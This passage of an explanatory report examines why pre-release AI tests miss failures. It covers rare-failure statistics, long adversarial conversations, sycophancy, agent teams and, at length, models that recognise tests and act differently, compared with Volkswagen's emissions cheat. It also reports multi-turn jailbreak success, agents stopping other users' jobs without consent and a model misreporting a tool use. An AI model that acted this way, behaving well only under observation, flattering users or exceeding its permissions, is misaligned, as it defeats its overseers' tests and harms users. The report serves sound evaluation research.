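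Testers have several ways to detect such changes:

- **Compare with a frozen copy.** They keep the system exactly as they tested it, periodically give it a sample of recent real tasks and compare its behavior with that of the system in use.
- **Measure ordinary variation.** They run the same task many times from the same starting memory, so that they can distinguish a real change from chance differences between runs.
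- **Set a limit on drift.** They retest when the system's behavior has moved a certain distance from the original results.

The Oxford article warns that drift limits are not fully developed. Testers would need to decide which behavior to measure and how much change is acceptable. A model whose behavior changes little on average could still have a serious new failure.

### Testing the model or the whole assembly

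During Operation Epic Fury, U.S. Central Command used Anthropic's model Claude through Palantir's Maven Smart System platform, according to Kane and Chaudhry's *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). A test of Claude alone would leave out the data that Maven supplied and the staff who used the results. The Department of Defense's manual requires testers to evaluate an AI model with the system's other components and its human operators. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) similarly cautions that technical measures of a module may not correlate directly with operational performance.

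Two models used together can produce failures that neither produces alone. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which two models each complied with less than 3 percent of an attacker's harmful requests. The attacker got unsafe results 43 percent of the time by using the two together. The attacker deliberately exploited the combination, so the figure does not predict the failure rate of an ordinary team of agents.

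Testing every configuration is rarely possible. A system with ten settings and three options for each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, configurations. Testers can cover every pair of options with far fewer, but they may miss failures that occur only when three or more particular options are combined. Richard and colleagues note that nobody has shown this shortcut to be reliable for agents.

**The argument from identical models.** Vishwarupe and colleagues make the most general case against relying on tests of the model alone. They write deployed behavior as:

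**B = f(M, S, C)**

Here *M* is the model's weights. *S* is the scaffolding around it, such as instructions, memory and tools. *C* is the context, including the users, their tasks and any human oversight.

Suppose two medical services use the same model. One passes patients' questions straight to it, while the other instructs it to ask about medical history, current medicines and allergies before giving advice. When a patient asks about a drug interaction, the first service answers at once and the second asks for the missing information. A test of the model alone can't detect this difference, because both services use the same weights.

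The argument is sound but limited. Tests of the model alone can still be useful, and how much they miss depends on how strongly the scaffolding and context affect the behavior in question. The argument also isn't an objection to developers' tests in general, because a developer can test the complete system it plans to release.

None of the 16 benchmarks in the review measured whether a system helps users check its answers, and only τ-bench addressed whether users can steer how the system works, and then only partially. Even WildBench, which draws its tasks from more than a million real conversations with chatbots, scores a single response to each task. The researchers concede that they took their criteria largely from research on how people interact with computers, and that criteria from AI safety research would produce a different review.

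To see whether scaffolding matters in practice, Vishwarupe and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout. Each model answered 15 medical, legal and technical prompts under four sets of instructions, producing 180 transcripts. Under one set, the model had to state its assumptions and uncertainties and suggest ways to check its answer. Coders, who did not know which instructions the model had received, scored each response from 0 to 2 on how well it helped the user verify the answer.

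On unclear requests, these instructions raised Claude's average score from 0.42 to 2.00. GPT-4o averaged 0.33 under all four sets. The instructions had little effect on Llama, which scored highest without any of the special ones.

A plain test would therefore have badly underestimated how much Claude could help users under the right instructions. It would have correctly predicted GPT-4o's other results. Testers could not have known about this difference without varying the instructions. The study was small, however, and changed only the instructions, leaving out memory, tools and real users. It also measured helpful habits, so it can't show whether deception or unauthorized action depends as much on scaffolding.

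Companies already evaluate complete systems through usage records and A/B tests, but Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that these usually measure clicks, speed, returning users and completed tasks. Such figures show whether a product meets the company's goals, but not whether users can check its answers or who has to notice and correct misunderstandings.

The reply is fair for the measures it lists, but a company could also search its records for deception or unauthorized actions. That would be developer testing under real conditions, and outsiders would learn the results only if the company shared them. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept a stronger version of the objection, that the field should standardize what companies already do. They propose that anyone who claims a system is aligned should report the exact configuration tested and the deployments the claim covers.

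## Which alignment failures appear only in deployment?

Earlier tests could have found some of the alignment failures that come to light only after a company releases a model. A *missed failure* is one that a more realistic test before release would probably have shown, as in the defense example of the turret that testers tried only on a parked vehicle. A *deployment-only failure* is one that no feasible test before release would be likely to show. It may be too rare, take too long to develop, or depend on how people and other systems react to the finished product.

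Developers can catch the failures their tests missed by improving the tests, but for failures that appear only in deployment, they have to monitor the system in use and limit the damage it can do. The boundary between the two kinds of failure depends on the testing budget, since a company that can afford 100 times as many trials can find rarer failures before deployment.

Most evidence about these failures comes from laboratory studies. If researchers can produce a failure in a laboratory, a developer could have looked for it before release, so these studies mainly show what ordinary tests leave out. Other sections cover two things that add to the problem: models that recognize a test, and systems that change through updates or memory.

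### Failures too rare for the test

Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound on the rate is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

**(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n**

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand as the seminal discussion. Medical researchers use the rule for side effects that have not occurred in a trial.

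*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates an upper bound on a model's failure rate from its safety test results. AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful prompts. If a model answers none of them harmfully, its failure rate is below 0.57 percent, or one in 174, with 95 percent confidence. A model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still have a 59 percent chance of a perfect score.

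Public chatbots handle far more conversations than any benchmark includes. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan et al.) gives the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears in a sample of 1 million is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^1,000,000, or about 9.5 percent. In 10 billion conversations, it would occur about 1,000 times.

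| Test conversations without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in 10 billion conversations at that rate | Chance that a one-in-10-million failure appears in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 30 million | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | 3 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 1% |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 30,000 | 9.5% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1,000 | 95% |

Real audits are less sensitive than the rule of three suggests. Williams and colleagues at OpenAI searched about 700,000 responses from ChatGPT traffic for new kinds of misbehavior. The rule would put the bound at about one in 233,000, but they reported a smallest detectable rate of one in 35,000. They assumed the audit would detect a new kind of misbehavior only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds at once.

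Watching for several kinds of failure weakens the bound, even when a single example is enough to reveal each kind. A simple correction for ten kinds raises the bound from 3/n to about 5.3/n.

### When the rule of three misleads

The rule assumes that the trials are independent, but benchmark writers often produce many prompts from one template, and a model tends to pass or fail such prompts together. Kaur uses a standard approximation for the effective number of trials:

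**effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)**

Here *m* is the average number of prompts in a family and *ρ* is the correlation between results within a family. With families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, a test of 1,000 prompts provides about as much information as 294 independent ones. The upper bound then rises from 0.3 percent to roughly 1 percent. Similarly, if an expert sends a model 100 messages and adapts each to the last reply, the whole exchange counts as one trial.

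The trials must also come from the same mix of conditions as real use. Kaur compared the prompts in two safety benchmarks with 9,089 real queries to chatbots. By two measures of similarity, the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. Unless there is reason to think that benchmark prompts and real queries produce similar failure rates, a perfect benchmark score sets no limit on failures in real use. The comparison covers only ordinary queries, so the benchmarks may still resemble real attacks.

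Graders can miss failures too. If a grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. The failure rate may also rise after release, for example when attackers share a method that works.

**Forecasting from near misses.** Testers can learn about rare failures without seeing one. A model's answers to the same prompt vary, so a prompt that gets a safe answer in one test might get a harmful one once in 1,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) estimates the probability *p* of a harmful answer to each test prompt and converts it to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). Among the riskiest prompts, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. The paper fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it to predict how risky the riskiest prompt would be in a much larger set.

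One forecasting method uses 100 to 1,000 test prompts to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. In trials on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemicals and biological substances, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 percent of the time, and too low 34 percent of the time. The method can therefore predict some failures that testers could not otherwise detect. However, it assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same source and that attackers don't adapt, and testers must already know which failure to measure.

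### Very long conversations

Many safety tests score a model's answer to a single harmful request. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three fairly small models by having a second copy of each play a user who kept pursuing the same harmful goal. They used two requests, one for specialized medical advice and one about building weapons. An automated classifier judged each reply.

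Depending on the model and the request, the share of safe replies fell from 85 to 100 percent at the first reply to 38 to 61 percent at the sixth and 15 to 44 percent at the fifty-first. Most of the decline came by the sixth reply. On the medical request, for example, the safe share for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B fell from 90 to 46 percent by then, and to 28 percent by the fifty-first. A test of about a dozen messages would have revealed most of the problem, so this is largely a missed failure.

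The safe share kept falling even in stretches where the classifier rated the simulated user's messages as increasingly harmless. Salmani and Lewis suggest that a model's earlier concessions stay in the conversation and make further ones more likely. They also warn that a harmless-looking message may still pursue a harmful goal. They used only one classifier and did not check its judgments against people's.

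*ADVERSA* (2026) provides evidence against a general decline in refusal as conversations continue. When attacks on the frontier models it tested failed, the models did not gradually become more compliant. Their replies varied at first and then settled into refusal. But this pattern describes only the failed attacks, so it can't show that persistence never works.

Agents can become more vulnerable to attack over just a few turns. *Alignment Is Local* (2026) tested three models that operate graphical interfaces, with a guardrail meant to make them refuse harmful requests. For every model, attacks succeeded about 20 percentage points more often in four-turn sequences than in separate requests. Attacks on Claude with the guardrail succeeded 44.2 percent of the time over four turns, compared with 33.7 percent for single requests without the guardrail.

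**Slow changes without an attacker.** A model may also recognize too late that a user needs help. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions*, sent 15 models the same 30 messages, one for each day of a simulated month. The messages portrayed a stressed, isolated man sliding from odd experiences into psychosis. Four trained psychology students rated whether each reply treated his condition as a possible clinical problem.

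| Day a model first described the problem in clinical terms | Models |
|---|---|
| 3 to 6 | Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 |
| 7 to 14 | GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking |
| 21 to 26 | Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Never | Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-V3, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro |

A test that stopped after two weeks could not have distinguished the six late models from the four that never recognized the problem. Models that did recognize it didn't always respond well. Neither GPT-5.1 model advised the man to take a break from the chatbot, and Sterna and colleagues judged that Claude Haiku 4.5 treated his experiences as an illness too soon. Each model had only one conversation, so another run might have produced different dates.

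*Lost in Delusion* (2026) used matched conversations to isolate the effect of users' delusional beliefs. In one comparison, a model identified the risk to a distressed user and intervened, but when the distress came with delusions, the same model described self-harm as meaningful and did not intervene.

Testers can run a month of scripted messages in far less than a month. But the scripted user says the same things whatever the model replies, so the test can't show how a real user's beliefs might change in response.

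### Models and users that influence each other

*Sycophancy* is the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Most tests for it begin with an empty conversation, although many chatbots now keep information about their users between conversations.

*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) collected two weeks of real conversations between 38 American college students and a chatbot based on GPT 4.1 Mini. The students sent an average of 90 queries each. The researchers then asked five models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without the students' chat histories, and used another model to judge whether the advice was too approving.

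Giving a model a *memory profile*, a summary of what the chatbot had learned about the student, increased sycophancy by 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent for GPT 4.1 Mini. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change. Llama 4 Scout became 15 percent more sycophantic even after artificial conversations that had nothing to do with the student. A test without any history would therefore have understated sycophancy in most of these models.

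The study measures only how the user's history affects the model's answers. The students never experienced the effects of the more flattering advice, so the study can't show whether that advice would have changed what they asked next.

*AI Psychosis* (2026) examined how delusion-related language develops over many turns. The pattern weakened substantially when the AI adjusted its replies to how much of this language the user was currently using. A developer could test such a safeguard before release, but learning its lasting effect on people would take longer.

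Replaying old conversations with a new model has the same limit, because the recorded users were answering the old model. Williams and colleagues regenerated only the next reply in each conversation. Simulating several turns did not noticeably improve their forecasts in preliminary experiments, but they acknowledge their method may miss ways users and models adapt to each other.

The company can also become part of the loop by training the model on users' ratings. If users rate flattery highly, later versions may flatter more. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update in 2025 because it was sycophantic.

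A company could have volunteers use the actual new model for several weeks before release, which would reveal some failures that otherwise appear only in deployment. But a small trial would probably include few of the most vulnerable people, and a short one could not show effects that take months to appear.

### Real tools and permissions

A test of an agent may replace a company's email system with an imitation that never fails, holds no private messages and can't send anything to the outside world. An agent that behaves well in this test may still misuse the real email system.

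*Calculator hacking*, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web, shows how much the test environment can matter. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would do this 1.7 times per 100,000 responses. The actual rate was 35.2 per 100,000, about 21 times the prediction.

They separated errors caused by the test environment from those caused by a different mix of conversations. The environment was the main cause of error in most of their worst forecasts. With a perfect copy of the real environment, their largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5. They suspect the main fault was a difference, since corrected, between the software that generated test replies and the software in the live product. If so, calculator hacking is an example of an unrealistic test rather than a failure that only real use could show.

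Giving an unreleased model access to live systems makes a test more realistic, but Williams and colleagues point out that the model could leak private data or make damaging changes during the test. Copying those systems exactly is often impractical because a typical agent task may involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change files and services. Some failures may therefore be too risky or expensive to test for, even though testers know what to look for.

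Small risks also accumulate over long tasks. If an agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of an unauthorized action at each step, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one such action in a 500-step task is about 4.9 percent. The steps are probably not independent, since one mistake can lead to another or make the agent stop. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) cautions that a test without failures puts an upper bound on the risk of a multi-step operation only if testers also model the consequences of failure.

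New permissions can change people's work as well. Richard and colleagues note that putting an agent into service changes who decides what and who shares information with whom, which can affect the team's performance even if the technology stays the same. They conclude that testers can gather some evidence only once a system is in service, so the decision to field it has to remain open to review.

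### Groups of agents

A developer may test one agent at a time and then deploy many together. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams whose agents all ran on the same Claude model and worked toward the same goal. In the main experiments, a manager agent divided the work among eight programmer agents, which could not message one another.

One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The agents' goals were to catch at least 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. The researchers made it impossible to meet both, so the agents had to choose how much safety to give up. In the test set of 100 patients, catching 95 percent of cases meant treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which alone brought the average cost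 across all 100 to $1,080.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs detected sepsis cases at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times per model.

The pattern changed when the task was to recommend popular news articles while avoiding misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A team's result on one task was therefore a poor guide to its result on another. Teams also did worse than single agents on consulting proposals, clearly with Opus 4.1 and less clearly with most other models.

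Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the teams' worse sepsis results to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each agent leaves a shared problem to the others. Programmers kept to their own parts of the program. Teams were less likely than single agents to test the whole program, notice that it would miss sick patients, and try to fix it.

A statistical analysis supports this explanation. Across the five models, single agents scored an average of 24 points higher than teams. After the researchers accounted for testing, noticing and fixing, the difference was 4 points, so these behaviors statistically explained 84 percent of the gap. The analysis doesn't prove that the behaviors caused the gap, because the researchers did not assign them at random. The model that labeled the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have influenced its labels, although it had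 to support them with quotations. In the news task, the behaviors consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7.

Having agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a safety specification and give a programmer the authority to fix safety problems anywhere in the program. A developer that plans to deploy such teams can test all of this before release. The results may not apply to other companies' models or to tasks whose goals don't conflict.

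**Agents with different users.** *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studied agents that each serve a different person but share a limited resource. It compared teams of these agents with a single coordinator agent that serves everyone, in 77 scenarios and with up to five models. The table gives the results for Claude Opus 5 when the agents in a team could communicate.

| Shared resource | Measure | Team | Coordinator |
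|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | Value of completed jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30% | 64% |
| Queue for adding code before a deadline | Value of completed changes, as a share of the best possible | 81% | 92% |
| Clinic's appointment calendar | Urgent patient seen in time and displaced patient rebooked | 70.5% | 84.3% |

In the remaining scenarios, which involved group meals and travel bookings, coordinators honored a particular user's request about twice as often as teams did. The request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often ordered before reading it. When the researchers reran failed cases and required agents to read their messages before ordering, Opus 5 succeeded in 73.1 percent of them, compared with 45.5 percent without that requirement.

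Larger teams also had a problem with inactive agents. In groups of four sharing the computing budget, 66 percent of Sonnet 5 agents acted at least once, compared with 10 percent in groups of 16.

Some of these results show poor coordination rather than misalignment, but others come closer to an alignment failure. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 never did. But in the meal and travel scenarios, an agent made an unfounded claim about a person in 58 percent of Opus 5's team runs. AI judges identified both behaviors, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check those judgments against human ones.

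A group of agents can also fail in a way that its members' overall choices don't reveal. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) had groups of nine agents choose between resources to complete eight jobs. In one condition all nine saw the same arbitrary number, and in another each saw a different one. For the model Sol, one resource received almost the same number of requests in both conditions, 158 and 160 out of 216. But nine groups completed every job when the numbers differed, and none did when they matched.

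These experiments reproduced group failures with agents that the researchers chose and controlled. After release, agents from different companies may interact in the same calendar, market or code repository, and no single developer can see all their instructions. Paliskara and colleagues note that such groups may not have a team lead available. Failures that depend on a particular mix of outside agents are among the hardest to test for in advance.

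### What would expose each kind of failure

An independent tester can add realism by writing better scenarios or recruiting users, but usually can't match a company's volume of use. Williams and colleagues found that private usage records gave the best forecasts, and only developers have those. For agents and groups, even the developer may see only part of what happened.

| Mechanism | Would more realism expose it? | Would more volume? | Would more time? | Who holds the data needed? |
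|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare failures | Only in part, by making the sample match real use | Yes, within the budget | Yes, as use accumulates | The developer |
| Very long interactions | Yes, with long conversations in the test | Only for rare cases | Yes, for changes over months | The developer, or the company whose product uses the model |
| Feedback between model and user | In part, if real users respond to the new model | Yes, to include the few most vulnerable users | Yes | The developer has the conversations, but users know more about the effects on their lives |
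| Real tools and permissions | Yes, as far as testers can do it safely | Yes, for rare combinations of actions | Yes, if tools or permissions change | The developer and the customers whose systems the agent uses |
| Groups with one owner | Yes, by testing the whole team | Yes, for rare interactions | Sometimes, as the team's work changes | The company that runs the team |
| Groups with several owners | In part, because the mix of agents is unknown | Yes, across many mixes | Yes, as new agents join | Split among developers, users and shared platforms |

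## Do models behave differently when they recognize a test?

A test can recreate the conditions of real use and still mislead, if the model recognizes the test and acts differently because of it. Researchers discuss this problem under the name *evaluation awareness*, a term that covers three separate things:

- **Recognition.** When someone asks, the model can tell a test transcript from a record of real use.
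- **Stated awareness.** Without anyone asking, the model writes in its reasoning or its answer that it may be in a test.
- **Changed behavior.** The model acts differently because it has recognized the test.

Recognizing a test directly biases the result only if the model behaves differently because of it. A model may recognize every mathematics exam and still solve the problems exactly as it would for a customer. Recognition makes a change in behavior possible, and a model's statement that it is being tested is a sign of recognition, but neither shows that its behavior has changed.

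### How well models recognize tests

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) was the first systematic measurement of whether models can recognize a test. According to *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026), Needham's team collected 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked nine frontier models which ones came from tests. A model's score is the chance that it rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores reached 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents at work.

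Li and colleagues repeated the exercise with 12 newer models and 746 transcripts. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each beat their company's older ones. A question wording that worked well for one model could leave another scoring close to chance, so the researchers chose up to five questions for each model from a set of 20.

They also found that models respond to things other than the difference between tests and real use. Every model they asked rated real conversations with Claude as less test-like than those with GPT or Gemini models. The identity of the model that wrote the answers explained 11 percent of the variation in these ratings, mostly because of its writing style.

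Li and colleagues treat such scores as an upper bound on what a model would notice without being asked. The bound holds only if the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

### OpenAI's comparison of tests and real traffic

Williams and colleagues at OpenAI, who replayed ChatGPT conversations to forecast misbehavior, also measured how often GPT-5.2 recognized tests. GPT-5.2 wrote all the responses, and separate runs of the model then examined them in three ways.

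To measure recognition, a detector read a whole transcript, with no memory of having written it, and labeled it as a test or real traffic. To measure stated awareness, a monitor searched the model's written reasoning for explicit statements that the model was in an alignment test. Another monitor looked for *metagaming*, or any reasoning about oversight. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives examples such as reasoning about what an evaluator might like or whether misbehavior would be discovered.

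| Source of the transcripts | Labeled as tests | Stated awareness | Metagaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed ChatGPT conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Reward-hacking tests (gaming the score) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench (public coding tasks) | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |
| AIME (a mathematics competition) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |
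| OpenAI-Proof QA (private questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |
| MonorepoBench (private coding tasks) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.9% |

The detector's reasoning mostly cited obvious features of the format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. When it mislabeled real conversations as tests, the users had often been trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

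The 26.8 percent figure for the scheming tests depends heavily on one test. Williams and colleagues pooled 15 tests, but about 6,000 of the 10,000 responses came from a test of whether the model would sabotage a safety evaluation. Stated awareness was 43.7 percent in that test and about 1.8 percent in the other 14 combined. Even 1.8 percent is roughly 100 times the rate in real traffic.

In eight of the 15 tests, the monitor found no stated awareness, yet the detector labeled nearly every transcript from them as a test. A model may therefore be able to recognize a test without mentioning it.

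The monitors also rated how much the model's stated awareness affected its decisions, on a scale from 0 to 4. The average was 1.14 in the scheming tests and 0.0006 in real traffic. These averages include responses with no stated awareness, so they largely reflect how often the model stated awareness. The ratings are also one model's interpretation of another's reasoning, which can suggest a cause but can't establish it.

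Replayed conversations produced rates close to those of real traffic, presumably because real users wrote the prompts. OpenAI concludes that models don't seem able to tell the two apart. The similar rates support this, although the detector's task was to spot tests, not to distinguish replays from live conversations.

### Awareness that models do not state

A model can start saying more often that it is being tested without getting better at recognizing tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* reports 2025 tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Sonnet 4.5 mentioned being in an evaluation 16.6 percent of the time, compared with 3.5 percent for Sonnet 4 and 1.6 percent for Opus 4.1. But when the institute asked it to label tests, it did no better than earlier models. Anthropic concluded that the model may already have been able to recognize tests early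 in the later stages of training, and that training made this recognition more prominent.

Researchers can also look for awareness inside a model. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) studied six open-weight models, whose learned values anyone can download. They built a *probe*, a simple formula that uses a model's internal activity to rate how test-like a prompt is. At the best point in each model, the probe separated benchmark prompts from real conversations with a score above 0.7. But at least 93.9 percent of each model's answers to a set of honesty questions showed no stated awareness of being tested. Across individual prompts, the probe's rating barely correlated with stated awareness.

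A probe may respond to any difference between benchmark questions and ordinary chat, such as length or tone, so it can't show on its own that a model represents the idea of a test. Models trained to act differently in tests provide clearer evidence. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained coding models to use type hints (optional labels for the kinds of data in a program) more often in tests. They then rewrote the models' reasoning until their detector found no mention of a test. One model still used type hints 7 percentage points more often in tests, and another 65 points more.

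These models show that behavior can depend on a test that the written reasoning doesn't mention. They can't show how common this is in ordinary models, because the researchers trained the behavior into these models. *Measuring non-verbalised eval awareness by implanting eval*, which also studied models with the type-hint habit, found that they normally stated nearly all of their awareness of being tested, except when told to answer immediately, without reasoning.

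### Experiments that raise or lower awareness

To show that awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior, researchers have to change that awareness while keeping the task the same. They can tell the model whether it is in a test, edit its written reasoning, or use *steering*, which adds or removes a pattern of internal activity while the model writes.

Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found early causal evidence that awareness of a test lowered covert behavior and unawareness raised it. Their 2025 paper, *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, introduced the scheming tests that OpenAI later used on GPT-5.2. Their training reduced the rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. Because of the effect of awareness, they could not rule out that some of this improvement came from the model recognizing the tests.

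Anthropic compared Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity on alignment tests early in post-training with that of the final version. Patterns associated with fake content, fiction and machine-generated text had grown stronger. The company then suppressed such patterns to see how the model would act if it treated the situations as real.

Misaligned behavior increased in some scenarios, and the size of the increase depended on the scenario and the pattern. The model mainly became more willing to follow harmful instructions or go along with a leading scenario, and it didn't begin to pursue hidden goals. Even in the worst case, it was no more misaligned than the earlier models Sonnet 4 or Opus 4.1. Anthropic concluded that awareness of being tested explained some, but not all, of the new model's better results on certain tests.

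Steering a model to be less suspicious that a scenario is fake may also make it less suspicious of dishonest users, which alone could make it more willing to help with harmful requests. The experiment can't fully separate these two effects.

**Instructions about the test.** *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used a model trained to produce a particular marker when it recognized a test. Telling the model in its standing instructions that the scenario was an evaluation made the marker more frequent, while telling it the opposite brought the marker's frequency close to zero. Telling the model that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a company can also test a model after deploying it. Steering worked less well than plain instructions in this experiment.

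**Edited reasoning.** In *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal*, Zhuang and Aranguri (2026) chose 55 harmful requests that often led the open-weight model Qwen3-32B to mention testing, and collected 500 of its responses to each.

| What the model's reasoning said | Share of requests refused |
|---|---|
| Nothing about a test | 34.7% |
| The user is testing its abilities | 42.6% |
| The user is testing its safety limits | 79.8% |

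These rates alone don't show that awareness causes refusals, because an especially alarming request could lead to both. Giving every request equal weight reduces the difference between the top and bottom rows from 45 percentage points to 35.

Zhuang and Aranguri therefore started from responses with no mention of a test. They replaced one sentence of the reasoning and let the model continue from there 50 times. The model refused 21.9 percentage points more often after a sentence about testing its ability to refuse than after one about testing its ability to follow complex instructions. Of the 11 sentences they tried, 10 moved refusals in the expected direction.

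The experiment shows that the kind of test a model describes in its reasoning can affect what it does next. But it compared two framings, so it doesn't measure how behavior differs between a test and real use. The researchers also selected requests for high awareness, so the effect on an average request may be smaller.

### Small effects and effects in the opposite direction

Anthropic reported in 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 stated significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that its internal activity largely distinguished tests from real use. Anthropic described the effects on the model's behavior so far as "only modest".

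The effects may also differ by type of behavior. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes steering experiments that suppressed the model's awareness of being tested. The model then cooperated more with misuse, but deception, power-seeking and self-preservation changed little. The summary also describes a case in which the model refused for genuine ethical reasons, although its internal activity suggested that it had recognized a safety test.

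Recognizing a test can even make a model behave worse. Abdelnabi and Salem, in *Do LLMs Comply Differently During Tests?*, note that a model may help more readily with a harmful request that appears to have no real consequences. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found a similar pattern in Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model. Steering it toward deployment lowered attack success rates by 7.5 percentage points, and steering it toward evaluation raised them by the same amount. Steering with random patterns had no such effect.

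A test may understate or overstate a model's misbehavior if the model recognizes that it is being tested. For alignment tests of large commercial models, most of the available evidence suggests that recognized tests understate it. The size of the effect varies too much between models and tasks for a standard correction.

**Why awareness changes behavior.** A model would have a reason to behave well during tests whether or not it had hidden goals. Anthropic suspects that recognizing a test simply makes Claude's ethical principles more prominent. It found no evidence that Sonnet 4.5 was trying to fool its evaluators, though it cautioned that its search could have missed some.

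Sycophancy is another possible explanation. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) steered GPT-OSS-20b with patterns associated with sycophancy and with scheming, and both raised evaluation awareness by a similar amount. Behavior meant to meet researchers' expectations could therefore look much like scheming in a test. Either cause biases the test result, though how dangerous the model is depends on which one it is.

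### The Volkswagen comparison

Volkswagen's diesel cars are a well-known example of a product that detected when it was being tested. To certify a car's emissions in the United States, testers ran it through a fixed driving cycle on rollers in a laboratory. In September 2015 the Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of installing software that detected this cycle from the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure.

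The emission controls worked fully during the laboratory test, but the software weakened them in normal driving. The cars then emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Researchers at West Virginia University had already measured the difference. In a 2014 study for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, they used portable instruments to test diesel cars on the road. A Volkswagen Jetta exceeded the limit by a factor of 15 to 35, and a Passat by a factor of 5 to 20. Both cars met the limit on the standard cycle at the California regulator's laboratory. A BMW in the same study generally met the limit on the road as well, so road driving alone did not explain the excess.

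The Volkswagen case shows that a test's conditions matter as well as who runs it. Volkswagen did not run the California laboratory, but its cars still passed there because the laboratory used the test cycle that their software could recognize. Independent testers exposed the difference in the cars' behavior when they changed the conditions. Their independence mattered because Volkswagen had no incentive to publish such measurements.

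The comparison with AI fails in several respects:

- **Design.** People at Volkswagen wrote the software to pass the test. A model's sensitivity to tests can arise during training without anyone intending it, so its developer may not know about it.
- **Inspection.** Investigators could examine the car's software for rules that detected the cycle. A neural network has no such list of rules, and probes and steering provide only indirect evidence.
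- **Consistency.** The Volkswagen software switched between two modes. A model's response to a test may be partial and may vary from one attempt to the next.
- **Measurement.** Emissions are a physical quantity with a legal limit, and the excess appeared throughout ordinary driving. Deception by a model may be rare, and someone has to interpret a transcript to identify it.

A short road test was enough to expose the cars, but a few days of observing a model in real use might reveal nothing. Still, in both cases, testers need to take measurements under conditions that don't reveal the test and compare them with the official results.

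### What a good result from a recognizable test means

The bias follows from the same kind of weighted average as the vehicle test on smooth and rough ground:

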